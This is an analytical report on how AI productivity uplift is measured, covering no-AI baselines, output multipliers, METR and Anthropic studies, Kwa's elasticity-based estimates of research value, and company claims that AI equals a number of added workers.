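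METR thinks developers withheld tasks mainly because they expected more from AI, and partly because the pay was lower. It is considering shorter experiments with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. These changes could leave fewer tasks missing, but a task that someone can't do would still have no completion time. For such tasks, researchers could instead compare how many people succeed with and without AI.

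### How much of Anthropic's work was new

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27 percent of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Anthropic asked for work that "no one would have done" if Claude hadn't, which excludes tasks that would have gone to a colleague.

The number is imprecise because respondents chose among five bands, from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these bands, the true average could be anywhere from 17 to 37 percent.

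The 27 percent is also a share of the work done with Claude, not of all work. Staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, so the new work made up roughly 16 percent of the total (0.27 × 0.59). If it also took up 16 percent of their time and consisted entirely of new kinds of work, Feenstra's correction would give a gain of 19 percent with σ at 2 and 4.5 percent with σ at 5. But some of it, such as extra testing and documentation, was more of what staff already did, and the correction doesn't fit that kind of work well.

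Anthropic also found that 8.6 percent of tasks in its Claude Code records fixed "papercuts", small annoyances that staff would normally have put off. These records come from one tool and count tasks rather than the amount of work, so they don't confirm the 27 percent. Some fixes were small tools that speed up other tasks. Their reservation time should include the time they save later, so they could be worth more than they appear.

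The respondents may not be typical even of Anthropic's staff. About half answered open invitations in the company's chat channels, and the rest came from a group of 207 people contacted directly, 31 percent of whom replied. Their answers were not anonymous. Anthropic warned that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond, and that staff may have exaggerated its benefits. The survey also didn't separate work that staff couldn't have done from work they had never thought worth the time, so the 27 percent figure doesn't measure how much value the new work added.

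## Choosing the no-AI baseline

Every uplift figure compares work done with AI to one of several possible situations without it. A programmer who says that AI makes them twice as fast may be comparing their current work to their own work in 2022, to the work of a colleague who never took up AI, or to how they would work next Monday if the service went down. These comparisons can give very different numbers even if the programmer estimates each one correctly.

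| Baseline | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| No AI of any kind | How much does AI add in total? |
| The tools of a given year | How much more can people do than with that year's software? |
| The previous model | What does the upgrade add? |
| The same person, suddenly without AI | What would an outage cost? |
| A person or firm that has had time to adapt to having no AI | What would a lasting ban cost? |
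| A past period of the same organization | How much has output changed since then, for whatever reason? |

The first baseline is hard to set up. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. Some studies limited the comparison group to basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete. Another expected more cheating than in drug trials, because patients usually can't get the drug but anyone with internet access can open a chatbot.

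Even a programmer who follows the no-AI rules may rely on code that other people wrote with AI. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code accounted for about 4 percent of the code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. "Without AI" therefore usually means without certain AI tools. The experts advised saying which technology or way of working the AI replaces.

One way to do that is to fix the baseline to a year. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a set of tasks labeled with the hours an unaided person would have needed in 2022. A basic JavaScript interpreter, for example, might count as 80 hours. Researchers would then time people doing the same tasks with the latest coding agent. The post estimates that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per new model, and perhaps ten times that with experts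 in a valuable field. The baseline stays the same while tools and habits change, but the hour labels are estimates, and they get harder to check as fewer people work the way they did in 2022.

### Losing AI is different from never having had it

People who rely on AI get out of practice at working without it. *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, illustrates this with a hypothetical task that took an engineer 8 hours in 2024 and would take 20 hours without AI today. If the task now takes 4 hours with AI, the speedup is 2x compared with 2024 and 5x compared with working without AI today. The 2.5x difference comes from lost practice, so it would be wrong to say AI has made the work five times as fast as it used to be.

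Companies also build their work around AI. They may have more code than their staff can read unaided, fewer junior programmers, and delivery dates that depend on AI agents. A company that lost AI would face these problems immediately, without the people and routines it would have built up if it had never adopted AI. Suppose it ships 100 features a month with AI. It might ship 20 in the first month without AI and 40 a month after a year of hiring and retraining, but 50 a month if it had never adopted AI. AI therefore multiplies its output by 5, 2.5 or 2, depending on which of these baselines is used.

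Suddenly removing AI can also understate what it has contributed, because part of the benefit may stay with the person. For example, a customer support agent who has learned good answers from an AI's suggestions may keep using them during an outage.

Lost practice could also raise the speedup that a trial measures, because developers who now use AI every day may be slower without it than they once were. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) thought that their estimate had been lowered because some developers refused to work without AI. These two biases partly offset each other, by an unknown amount.

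Survey questions seldom separate the two situations. METR asked technical workers how much salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. Losing the tools for only a month leaves little time to adapt. Redwood Research's imagined trade, in which a company gives up AI for faster employees, should also specify how long those employees have worked without AI. A company will want a larger speedup if it pictures them on their first day without AI than if it pictures them a year later.

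### Chaining one uplift to another

Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids the problem, since nobody has to work without AI. Such a comparison is linked to the no-AI baseline by simple division. If one model makes people 2.5 times as fast as without AI and its successor makes them 4 times as fast, the successor adds a factor of 4 / 2.5, or 1.6. Let T₀ be the time without AI, T₁ the time with the first model and T₂ the time with the second:

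T₀/T₂ = (T₀/T₁) × (T₁/T₂)

T₁ cancels only if it is the same number in both fractions, so the factors must describe the same tasks and people and use the same definition of uplift.

METR's survey of technical workers comes close to meeting these conditions. It used the same wording for three dates to ask by what factor AI changed the value of respondents' work. The median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and, as a forecast, 2.5 for March 2027. The median grew by a factor of 1.54 in the first year and was forecast to grow by a factor of 1.25 in the second, so respondents expected a smaller proportional gain in the coming year than in the past one. These growth factors are approximate because a ratio of medians need not equal the median of people's own ratios, and because the March 2025 answers rely on memories a year old.

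Anthropic's staff surveys are a poorer match. The mean factor was 2.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 4 for Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests a 1.6-fold step, but the two figures are different kinds of mean. Using the Opus 4.6 median of 2 instead would give a twofold step.

People's skills can change between two comparisons, even when the same people take part in both. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that a group tested again six months later would perform differently, because people become more familiar with language models. If the first model was tested six months before the second, the second model's apparent gain includes the effect of six months of practice.

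Factors can also fail to multiply when people change their tasks. Take METR's engineer, who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests. A document always takes an hour. A pull request takes an hour without AI, 30 minutes with a first model and 6 minutes with a second, so the engineer writes four documents a day throughout but 4, 8 and then 40 pull requests. Applying METR's formulas for old and new tasks to each step gives:

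| Measure | First model against no AI | Second model against first | Product | Second model against no AI, calculated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.22 | 1.82 |
| Value uplift | 1.41 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Only value uplift multiplies exactly across the two steps, because the value of a day's work with the first model is the same number in both. The uplifts for old tasks and new tasks are measured on a set of tasks that changes between the steps. The product for old tasks overstates the speedup on the original workload, which is 1.82.

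Comparing each model only with the one before can also hide the total change. Six upgrades that each multiply a person's speed by 1.2 will roughly triple it, although none of them looks dramatic. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this kind of drift in the reference point a "boiling frog" problem.

### METR's fixed-task pilot

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that used an older model, Opus 4.6, as the baseline. All participants tried to shorten the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight. The speedup factor is 8 / 4.4, or about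 1.8.

This design avoids two problems in METR's earlier trials. Participants have no reason to drop out to avoid working without AI, and they can't hold back the tasks where AI would help most. *cyborg evals* also proposed comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. It recommended tasks with a wide range of possible scores, because pass-or-fail tasks stop distinguishing between models once everyone passes. A script's running time has such a range.

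This comparison requires the older model to stay available and unchanged. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed was planning a study when an update made the chosen model refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available.

The pilot covered only one task, on which people can measure their progress by running the script. Research that gives slower or vaguer feedback might benefit more or less from a better model. METR published the work as a research note, which gets less review than its research posts.

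The factor of 1.8 compares two models, so it isn't an uplift over having no AI. Multiplying it by the 2.52 from Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 wouldn't reliably show that Fable 5 makes people about 4.5 times as fast as without AI, because that would combine measured time on one task with different people's impressions of their whole job. The 1.8 also covers only active human time, so a whole project may speed up by less if people spend much of it waiting for agents or test runs to finish.

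### Same score or same time

METR compared the time people needed to reach the same score. Comparing the scores they reach in the same time can give a very different answer. Suppose the script took 60 minutes to run at first, and people with the older model got it down to 20 minutes after eight hours of work. People with the newer model got it down to 20 minutes after 4.4 hours and to 18 minutes after eight. They reached the same score 1.8 times as fast, but in the same time they produced a script that was only 1.11 times as fast (20 / 18). If they had used the remaining 3.6 hours to find a trick that cut the running time to 5 minutes, their script would have been 4 times as fast, but the speedup in reaching the same score would still be 1.8.

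The same-time comparison depends on the scale of the score. A script that runs in 18 minutes instead of 20 is 11 percent faster, takes 10 percent less time, and saves 5 percent more time compared with the original 60 minutes (42 minutes instead of 40). The same-score comparison gives 1.8 on all three scales, because it depends only on when one group catches up with the other.

The speedup does depend on the target score, however. In the first version of the example, people with the older model might need 30 hours to get the script down to 18 minutes, so the speedup at that target would be 30 / 8, or 3.75. If they never got there, the speedup would be undefined, as it is for tasks that people can't do without AI. At a very easy target, the speedup might be close to 1, because both groups first have to read the script.

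The two comparisons are linked by a formula if the newer model makes every hour worth g hours with the older one, and the score grows in proportion to the time spent raised to a power k:

Score ratio in the same time = g^k

With g at 1.8, the score ratio is 1.8 if k is 1, 1.34 if k is 0.5, and 1.12 if k is 0.2. The faster returns diminish, the less a large time saving improves the score a team reaches by a fixed deadline. A team that has to meet a fixed specification should therefore use the same-score figure, and a team with a fixed deadline should use the same-time figure.

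### Counting AI's help twice in a forecast

Uplift measured against a no-AI baseline can also cause errors in forecasts, because recent trends already include help from AI. Suppose a team finished 100 projects last year, when AI doubled its output relative to no AI, and expects AI to multiply its output by 2.5 next year, also relative to no AI. Without AI the team would have finished 50 projects last year, so its forecast for next year should be 50 × 2.5, or 125, if nothing else changes. Multiplying 100 by 2.5 would give 250, which counts last year's doubling twice.

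The mistake is harder to spot when the trend is a rate of progress. Suppose models gain 12 points a year on some benchmark, and AI is making that progress 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A forecaster who extends the trend and then multiplies by 1.5 gets 18 points a year. But if AI keeps helping as much as it does now, the pace stays at 12. If its help grows to a factor of 2, the pace rises to 16:

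Future pace = trend pace × (future uplift / uplift during the trend period)

This assumes a straight trend line. If the trend curves upward because AI's help has been growing, extending the curve already includes further growth in that help, so the forecaster should adjust only for growth beyond that.

In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined separately whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while the company was developing the model. If AI had already done so, the recent trend includes a large contribution from AI. If using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research, that is a reason to forecast faster progress only if the model adds something to what earlier models were already contributing.

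### Past periods as baselines

Companies can compare their output with their own records from before AI, but it isn't obvious which years count as before AI. Programmers were already using Copilot in 2022, and coding agents became common only later. Anthropic's baseline for code output, 2021 to 2024, therefore mixes years with very different amounts of AI help. If AI was already making people 1.2 times as productive in a baseline period, a threefold increase since then is a 3.6-fold increase relative to no AI, provided nothing else changed. An earlier baseline includes less AI use but leaves more time for other things to change.

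Staff growth is the easiest of these changes to adjust for. If a company grows from 100 to 300 people and its output rises ninefold, output per person has tripled. Adjusting for the other changes takes judgment. Better testing software might have raised output per person by 25 percent without any AI, leaving a factor of 2.4 for AI (3 / 1.25). If the new employees were also less experienced, and this lowered output per person by 20 percent, AI's factor would be 3 again (2.4 / 0.8).

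The result also depends on who the company counts as a contributor. Suppose 100 engineers used to merge 10 code changes a month each and now merge 30, while 100 salespeople have started merging 2 each using AI. The average per contributor has risen only from 10 to 16, a factor of 1.6, even though every engineer's output has tripled and the salespeople have added to the total. Kwa notes that Anthropic's count of active contributors includes anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months, so new occasional coders would pull the average down. If occasional coders had stopped contributing, the average would rise without anyone getting faster, but he thinks this is unlikely.

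The same problem arises for whole economies. US productivity rose temporarily during the pandemic, but *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) attributes most of that rise to changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their capacity. Since mid-2022, productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year, faster than in the 2010s. AI may have contributed, but the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. People had also begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic. Crediting AI with all the growth above the 2010s rate would include the effects of those changes.

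METR faced this problem when it compared Anthropic's recent pace of progress with that of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. The earlier period already included help from AI, so the 80 percent is a share of the increase since then and doesn't measure AI's total contribution.

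Companies could more easily separate the effect of AI from that of other changes when they introduce a new tool in stages. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using such rollouts as experiments, since companies often can't give everyone a tool at once. If the order in which teams get the tool is unrelated to their productivity, the teams still waiting show what would have happened over the same weeks without it. Those teams would probably still be using older AI tools, so the comparison would measure what the new tool adds to them.

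## Output multipliers: more code, more releases, more research

An output multiplier compares how much people produce in two periods, so nobody has to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. If a programmer merged 10 code changes a month before AI and merges 20 now, the output multiplier M is 2.

M depends on how long people spend on the counted work as well as on the speedup factor g:

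M = g × (hours on this work with AI / hours on this work before AI)

Suppose a code change used to take 8 hours and now takes 4, so g is 2. If the programmer still spends 80 hours a month on code changes, they merge 20 instead of 10, and M is also 2. M is 1 if they cut back to 40 hours and 3 if they go up to 120.

M therefore equals g only if the hours, the quality of the work and the mix of tasks all stay the same. If the quality or the mix changes, the count measures different things in the two periods. For example, a programmer who splits every change into two smaller ones doubles the count without doing any more work.

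### Several agents at once

When one person runs several AI agents, output can rise even if each task takes longer. Suppose a programmer takes 2 hours to fix a bug by hand, or four bugs in an eight-hour day. An AI agent takes 3 hours per bug, but the programmer can keep four agents busy. Together the agents finish a fix every 45 minutes on average, or about 10.7 a day. The output multiplier is 2.7, although each bug takes 50 percent longer to fix.

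Time per bug can now mean two things. Measured from start to finish, it is 3 hours, a speedup factor of 0.67. Dividing the programmer's day by the number of bugs fixed gives 45 minutes, a factor of 2.7. The start-to-finish times add up to 32 hours in an eight-hour day because work on the bugs overlaps.

Some developers in METR's second trial had this problem because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. In METR's first trial, developers completed tasks one at a time. METR said in its transcript study that this design may understate what AI can do, and suggested letting participants work on several tasks at once or giving them larger tasks that suit several agents.

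Counting a whole day's output avoids having to divide the day between tasks. Epoch AI did this when it looked for days on which a Codex contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. The share of such days was 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025, or about two days out of 101. It then fell to 0.7 percent before rising, with most of the increase in the first half of 2026.

### A company that set out to double its output

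In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an output multiplier of 2.09. The same study contains several other ratios:

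| Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer, counting months with none | 2.31 |
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 |
| Main estimate of AI's effect on a developer's pull requests | 1.46 |
| Pull requests in the whole company | 3.1 |
| People reviewing pull requests | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 2.0 |

The estimate of 1.46 compares developers' output with their own output before they used AI, and with their colleagues' output in the same month. This removes the effects of anything that changed for the whole company at once, such as a new policy. It may also remove some of AI's effect, because better models reached everyone at about the same time. Other statistical methods give an average effect since adoption of 1.14 to 1.42. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output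 than about the size of the increase.

They also checked whether the developers had worked longer or split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target. Developers were active on about one more day per month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests got larger, with the median growing from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Counting lines of code instead of pull requests would have given a higher multiplier in He and colleagues' comparison, about 2.25 instead of 1.77.

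It is less clear whether quality stayed the same. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, but this measure misses many defects and barely reflects how easy the code is to maintain. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller gap in the public code of 224 organizations. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused it.

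An output multiplier per person also leaves out the cost of the AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The company did not limit this spending, and it had many new projects, where AI helped most. In code repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain in output from adopting AI was only about 12 percent and was not statistically significant. The researchers therefore regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

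### From lines of code to releases

Software passes through several stages before anyone uses it. Programmers write lines of code in files, save related changes as a "commit", and group commits into pull requests. They merge the pull requests into a project and eventually release it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI tools affected each stage, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the year before.

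They report that AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by up to 180 percent (a ratio of 2.8) and releases by 30 percent (a ratio of 1.3). The table gives the ratio at every stage, first for autocomplete alone and then for autocomplete and coding agents together. The middle column comes from a model explained below.

| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | All tools, measured |
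|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | (starting point) | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.51 | 1.54 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.3 |

In the model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, through a CES function. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by:

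[θ × A^r + (1 − θ)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ (theta) is the weight of the earlier stage's output. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, which makes code and human effort strong complements. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files changed by only 59 percent, and would raise output at each later stage by less. Agents did better than this model predicts for a tool that only writes code, probably because they also help with later stages. Some open pull requests on their own, for example.

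The ratios average each developer's percentage change and don't measure the change in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 percent, but total commits rise by only 11 percent. AI raised output most among the least active developers, so the average exceeds the growth in total output. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, the average increase in commits was 109 percent, but weighting developers by their earlier output gives roughly 70 percent.

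The table's release figures cover only developers who had made a release shortly before adopting the tool, which excludes most of the sample. The last column adds percentage increases from separate groups of developers, but multiplying the ratios would be more accurate if the people who adopted agents were already using autocomplete. The ratio would then be 3.3 for commits but still 1.3 for releases, making the drop from commits to releases steeper.

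Even released software may go unused. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether users have no more attention to give. The output multiplier here would be at least 2 if it counted new apps and about 1 if it measured their use.

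### Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code

Anthropic gives the baseline for its eightfold figure as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Lines of code per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, so any baseline within those years gives about the same ratio, but including 2025 would make it smaller. Kwa reads the multiplier from the company's data as 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 in the second.

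In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged. The output multiplier, M, can't be calculated from this percentage alone. If engineers wrote as much code as before and Claude added four times that amount, Claude's share would be 80 percent and M would be 5. Claude's share would also be 80 percent if it took over four fifths of the engineers' work and total output stayed the same, but M would then be 1.

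GitHub developers who adopted supervised agents changed 8.4 times as many lines of code but made only 1.2 times as many releases. Anthropic's engineers may differ from them in many ways, but these figures show that the number of lines changed is a poor measure of how much software gets released.

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out how much more research value Anthropic's staff were producing. He started with a Cobb-Douglas function in which the value of a researcher's work, Y, depends on the amount of code, C, and the amount of everything else, N. The exponent w is the share of time that went to coding before AI:

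Y = C^w × N^(1 − w)

The value uplift U is Y with AI divided by Y without it. Code output has grown by a factor of M. Under Cobb-Douglas, people keep dividing their time as before, and Kwa assumed that AI doesn't speed up anything except coding, so N stays the same and cancels. This leaves:

U = M^w

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, U is 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa interprets this as a serial labor multiplier. The overall research speedup also depends on computing power.

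He chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. The choice greatly affects U, which would be 2 if coding took a third of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70 percent.

### Why the elasticity hardly changes the answer

Kwa then replaced Cobb-Douglas with his CES formula for people who divide their time as well as possible:

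U = [w × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − w)]^(1/(σ − 1))

The share of time that then goes to coding is w × g^(σ − 1) / U^(σ − 1). Code output grows with both the speed of coding and the time spent on it, so:

M = g × (share of time on coding with AI / w) = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

With M at 8 and w at 0.5, each value of σ implies one speedup for coding, one time share and one value uplift.

| σ | Speedup factor for coding | Share of time on coding with AI | Value uplift |
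|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The value uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. With a higher σ, people move more time to coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to explain eight times as much code. But a given speedup is also worth more, because code can more easily take the place of other work. Near σ = 1, the combined effect on the logarithm of U is approximately:

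change in ln U = w × (1 − w) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, so when M is e², or about 7.39. When M is 8, the expression is only 0.08, so raising σ by 1 changes U by about 2 percent.

This is partly luck. If code output had grown 50-fold, the value uplift would be 3.7 with σ at 0.5 and 13.5 with σ at 2. The method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's output keeps growing. The method also requires a measure of output. Someone who knew only that coding had become eight times as fast would get a value uplift of 2.2 with σ at 0.5 and 4.5 with σ at 2.

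Kwa considers it reasonable to believe that coding is less than 23 times as fast and still takes up more than 17 percent of the time, which implies that σ is at least 0.5. Demirer and colleagues' lower estimate of 0.25 is for a different quantity, how well the output of one stage of software production can replace human effort at the next. If 0.25 were also right for a researcher's coding and other work, an eightfold increase in code would require coding to be about 270 times as fast and to take up only 1.5 percent of the time, which is hard to believe. Either coding and other research work can replace each other more easily than the stages of software production can, or people are writing more code than is best for their research.

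### Reasons the estimate may be too high

The calculation treats every line of code as equally valuable and equally easy to speed up. Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps more with routine code than with code where mistakes are costly. If coding time was previously split evenly between the two, the eightfold increase could come from writing routine code 22.6 times as fast and the rest 2.8 times as fast. Much of the new code would then be routine, and the value uplift would be 2.49. The uplift ranges from 2.33 if 90 percent of coding time went to routine code to 2.66 if 30 percent did.

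AI may also write longer code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI than when they couldn't, with a central estimate of 1.83 that Kwa calls "sketchy". Applying that estimate to Anthropic would reduce the multiplier from 8 to about 4.4, and the value uplift in Kwa's model with two kinds of code to between 1.84 and 2.08.

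Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than a factor of 2. AI was already writing most of the code when the multiplier was 2.5, and newer models don't seem much wordier, so this can't explain most of the rise from 2.5 to 8. He acknowledges that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

Some of the new code may do new things that are of little use. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. If half of Anthropic's code were worth a tenth as much per line as ordinary code, the eightfold increase would be worth only as much as a 4.4-fold increase in ordinary code, and the Cobb-Douglas estimate would fall to 2.1. The CES function already accounts for some of this, because extra code becomes less valuable as people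 write more of it. Kwa would lower the estimate further only if people write more low-value code than the function predicts.

Researchers might spend more time coding because they enjoy it. Suppose coding grows from half to three quarters of their time, which halves the time they spend on everything else. If they produce eight times as much code, the value of their work under Cobb-Douglas rises by a factor of √(8 × 0.5), or 2, instead of the 2.83 it would have risen by if they had kept spending as much time on everything else. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, but they could still shift toward coding because they enjoy it.

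Kwa thinks it unlikely that many occasional coders have stopped contributing, but if they had, output per contributor could rise a lot. For example, it would rise by a factor of 1.8 if half the contributors used to write a tenth as much code as the other half and then stopped.

The figure of 8 is also an average, which a few people could raise. Suppose everyone used to write the same amount, and now one contributor in ten writes 53 times as much and the others write three times as much. The average is still 8, but applying the square-root formula to each person separately gives an average value uplift of 2.3.

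Assuming that AI helps only with code probably makes the estimate too low. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything else, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa thinks that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the value of researchers' work at Anthropic, and his central estimate is about 2.5.

Nate Rush, one of Kwa's critics at METR and a co-author of the report on its 2025 trial, finds a twofold gain for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from one metric. Rush suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that low-value code might inflate the total by another factor of 2. That would leave about 2.5 times as much "real code" as before, and the square-root formula would give a value uplift of only 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa does about which people the average covers.

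## Claims that AI is worth a number of added engineers or researchers

Companies often describe a gain from AI as a number of workers. People know roughly what an engineer does and costs, so "worth 2,000 people" is easier to picture than a time saving of 11 percent. But companies calculate these equivalents differently, so the same AI can be worth 5 added engineers or 30.

### What companies counted

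Amazon's best-known figure is an estimate of the working time saved in 2024, when it used its coding assistant to move tens of thousands of applications to a newer version of the programming language Java. *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, puts the saving at more than 4,500 years of development work compared with upgrading by hand. AWS counted the dependencies it had migrated (outside code that a program relies on) and estimated that each typically takes a developer a day or more. At 220 working days a year, 4,500 years is about a million developer-days. The $260 million is a separate saving, from servers that Amazon no longer needed because the newer Java runs faster.

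A developer-year is an amount of work, so the total could mean 4,500 engineers working for one year or 900 working for five. The total would also halve if a dependency took half a day. Amazon might not have paid for all these upgrades without AI. If it would have left half the applications on the old version, AI replaced only about half as much human work.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, tied its figure to the volume of work. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in a month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Davies, 2024, *Klarna's AI bot is doing the work of 700 employees*). If all chats took equally long, the remaining third would take 350 agents. But the assistant probably handles the easier questions. If its chats would take a person half as long as the others, they would make up only half the work.

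By November 2025 Klarna had raised the figure to 853 agents and said the assistant had saved it $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. That is about $70,000 per agent, which is an annual figure only if Klarna saved the full $60 million in one year. Over the same period, the company scaled back its plans to replace human agents.

Klarna had also stopped hiring, and Fortune (2024) reported that its wage bill was shrinking. Hires avoided and wages saved are both unreliable measures of what AI contributes. Klarna was preparing to list its shares, which gave it another reason to hold down costs. It also promised to pass on part of the gain through faster pay rises, so its wage bill would understate the fall in staff numbers. If a company has 10 percent fewer staff and pays them 5 percent more, its wage bill falls by only 5.5 percent.

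Bank of America based its headcount claim on a time saving. On a January 2026 earnings call, chief executive Brian Moynihan said that the bank had 18,000 people who code and that AI had taken 30 percent out of the coding part of introducing a new product or change. He said this "saves us about 2,000 people", according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. If those employees did nothing but code, the saving would be 5,400 people. The lower figure implies that coding takes up about 37 percent of their time, so the bank seems to have allowed for the work AI doesn't speed up.

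The figure of 2,000 people measures hours saved rather than jobs cut. Banking Dive reported that the bank's headcount stayed at about 213,000 in 2025, although Moynihan expected it to fall in 2026. Matching the AI by hiring would take more than 2,000 people. If 16,000 people with AI can do what 18,000 did without it, then 18,000 people with AI can do the work of 20,250, an addition of 2,250. The difference between the number of people freed up and the number of hires needed grows as the AI saves more time. An AI that saves half of everyone's time frees up half the staff, but matching it by hiring would mean at least doubling the staff.

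### Four meanings of an added worker

A headcount equivalent can refer to hours displaced, copies of the current workers, the next people the company could hire, or faster workers. Suppose AI makes a team of ten engineers twice as fast at everything. The table shows what that AI is worth under each meaning.

| Meaning | Added engineers |
|---|---|
| Hours displaced: full-time jobs that would cover the hours saved on the old work | 5 |
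| Copies of the present engineers, if everyone's output adds up | 10 |
| Copies of the present engineers, if larger teams produce less per person | 17 |
| The next hires, if each contributes 60 percent as much as a present engineer | 28 |
| Faster workers | None, but the ten work twice as fast |

The third row uses an exponent of 0.7, explained below, and the fourth row is the third divided by 0.6. Copies are convenient to imagine, and METR has used them in a survey question, but no company can hire them. Real recruits don't know the company's code, and the strongest candidates may already work there or for a competitor. Greenblatt and Lifland argue in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that AI companies effectively cannot pay more to get faster or much better employees.

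The figures from AWS, Klarna and Bank of America are closest to hours displaced, which is the smallest number in the table. They may still be overstated, because a company can inflate the hours by including work it would never have paid people to do.

### More people or faster people

Redwood Research's parallel labor multiplier compares AI to having more copies of a company's workers, while its serial labor multiplier compares it to having faster workers. Greenblatt's earlier post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* sets conditions for the serial version that companies usually leave out of their claims. The company is allowed to spend as much on running AI as on salaries, and it has some time, such as six months, to work the AI into its routines. The faster employees in the comparison can use only the AI systems that were public in January 2023.

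In November 2026, Cotra estimated, with wide uncertainty, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. To explain this serial speedup, she told readers to picture each researcher living in a "time warp bubble" and experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than as a team of ten. She thought Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

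Making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers because many steps have to happen in order. Suppose a researcher works through 20 rounds of an investigation, each taking a day of thought and depending on the result of the last. Working twice as fast, the researcher finishes in 10 days. A second researcher could investigate something else but could not start round 12 before someone had finished round 11. Speeding up existing researchers also avoids the need to train new ones, and it shortens meetings.

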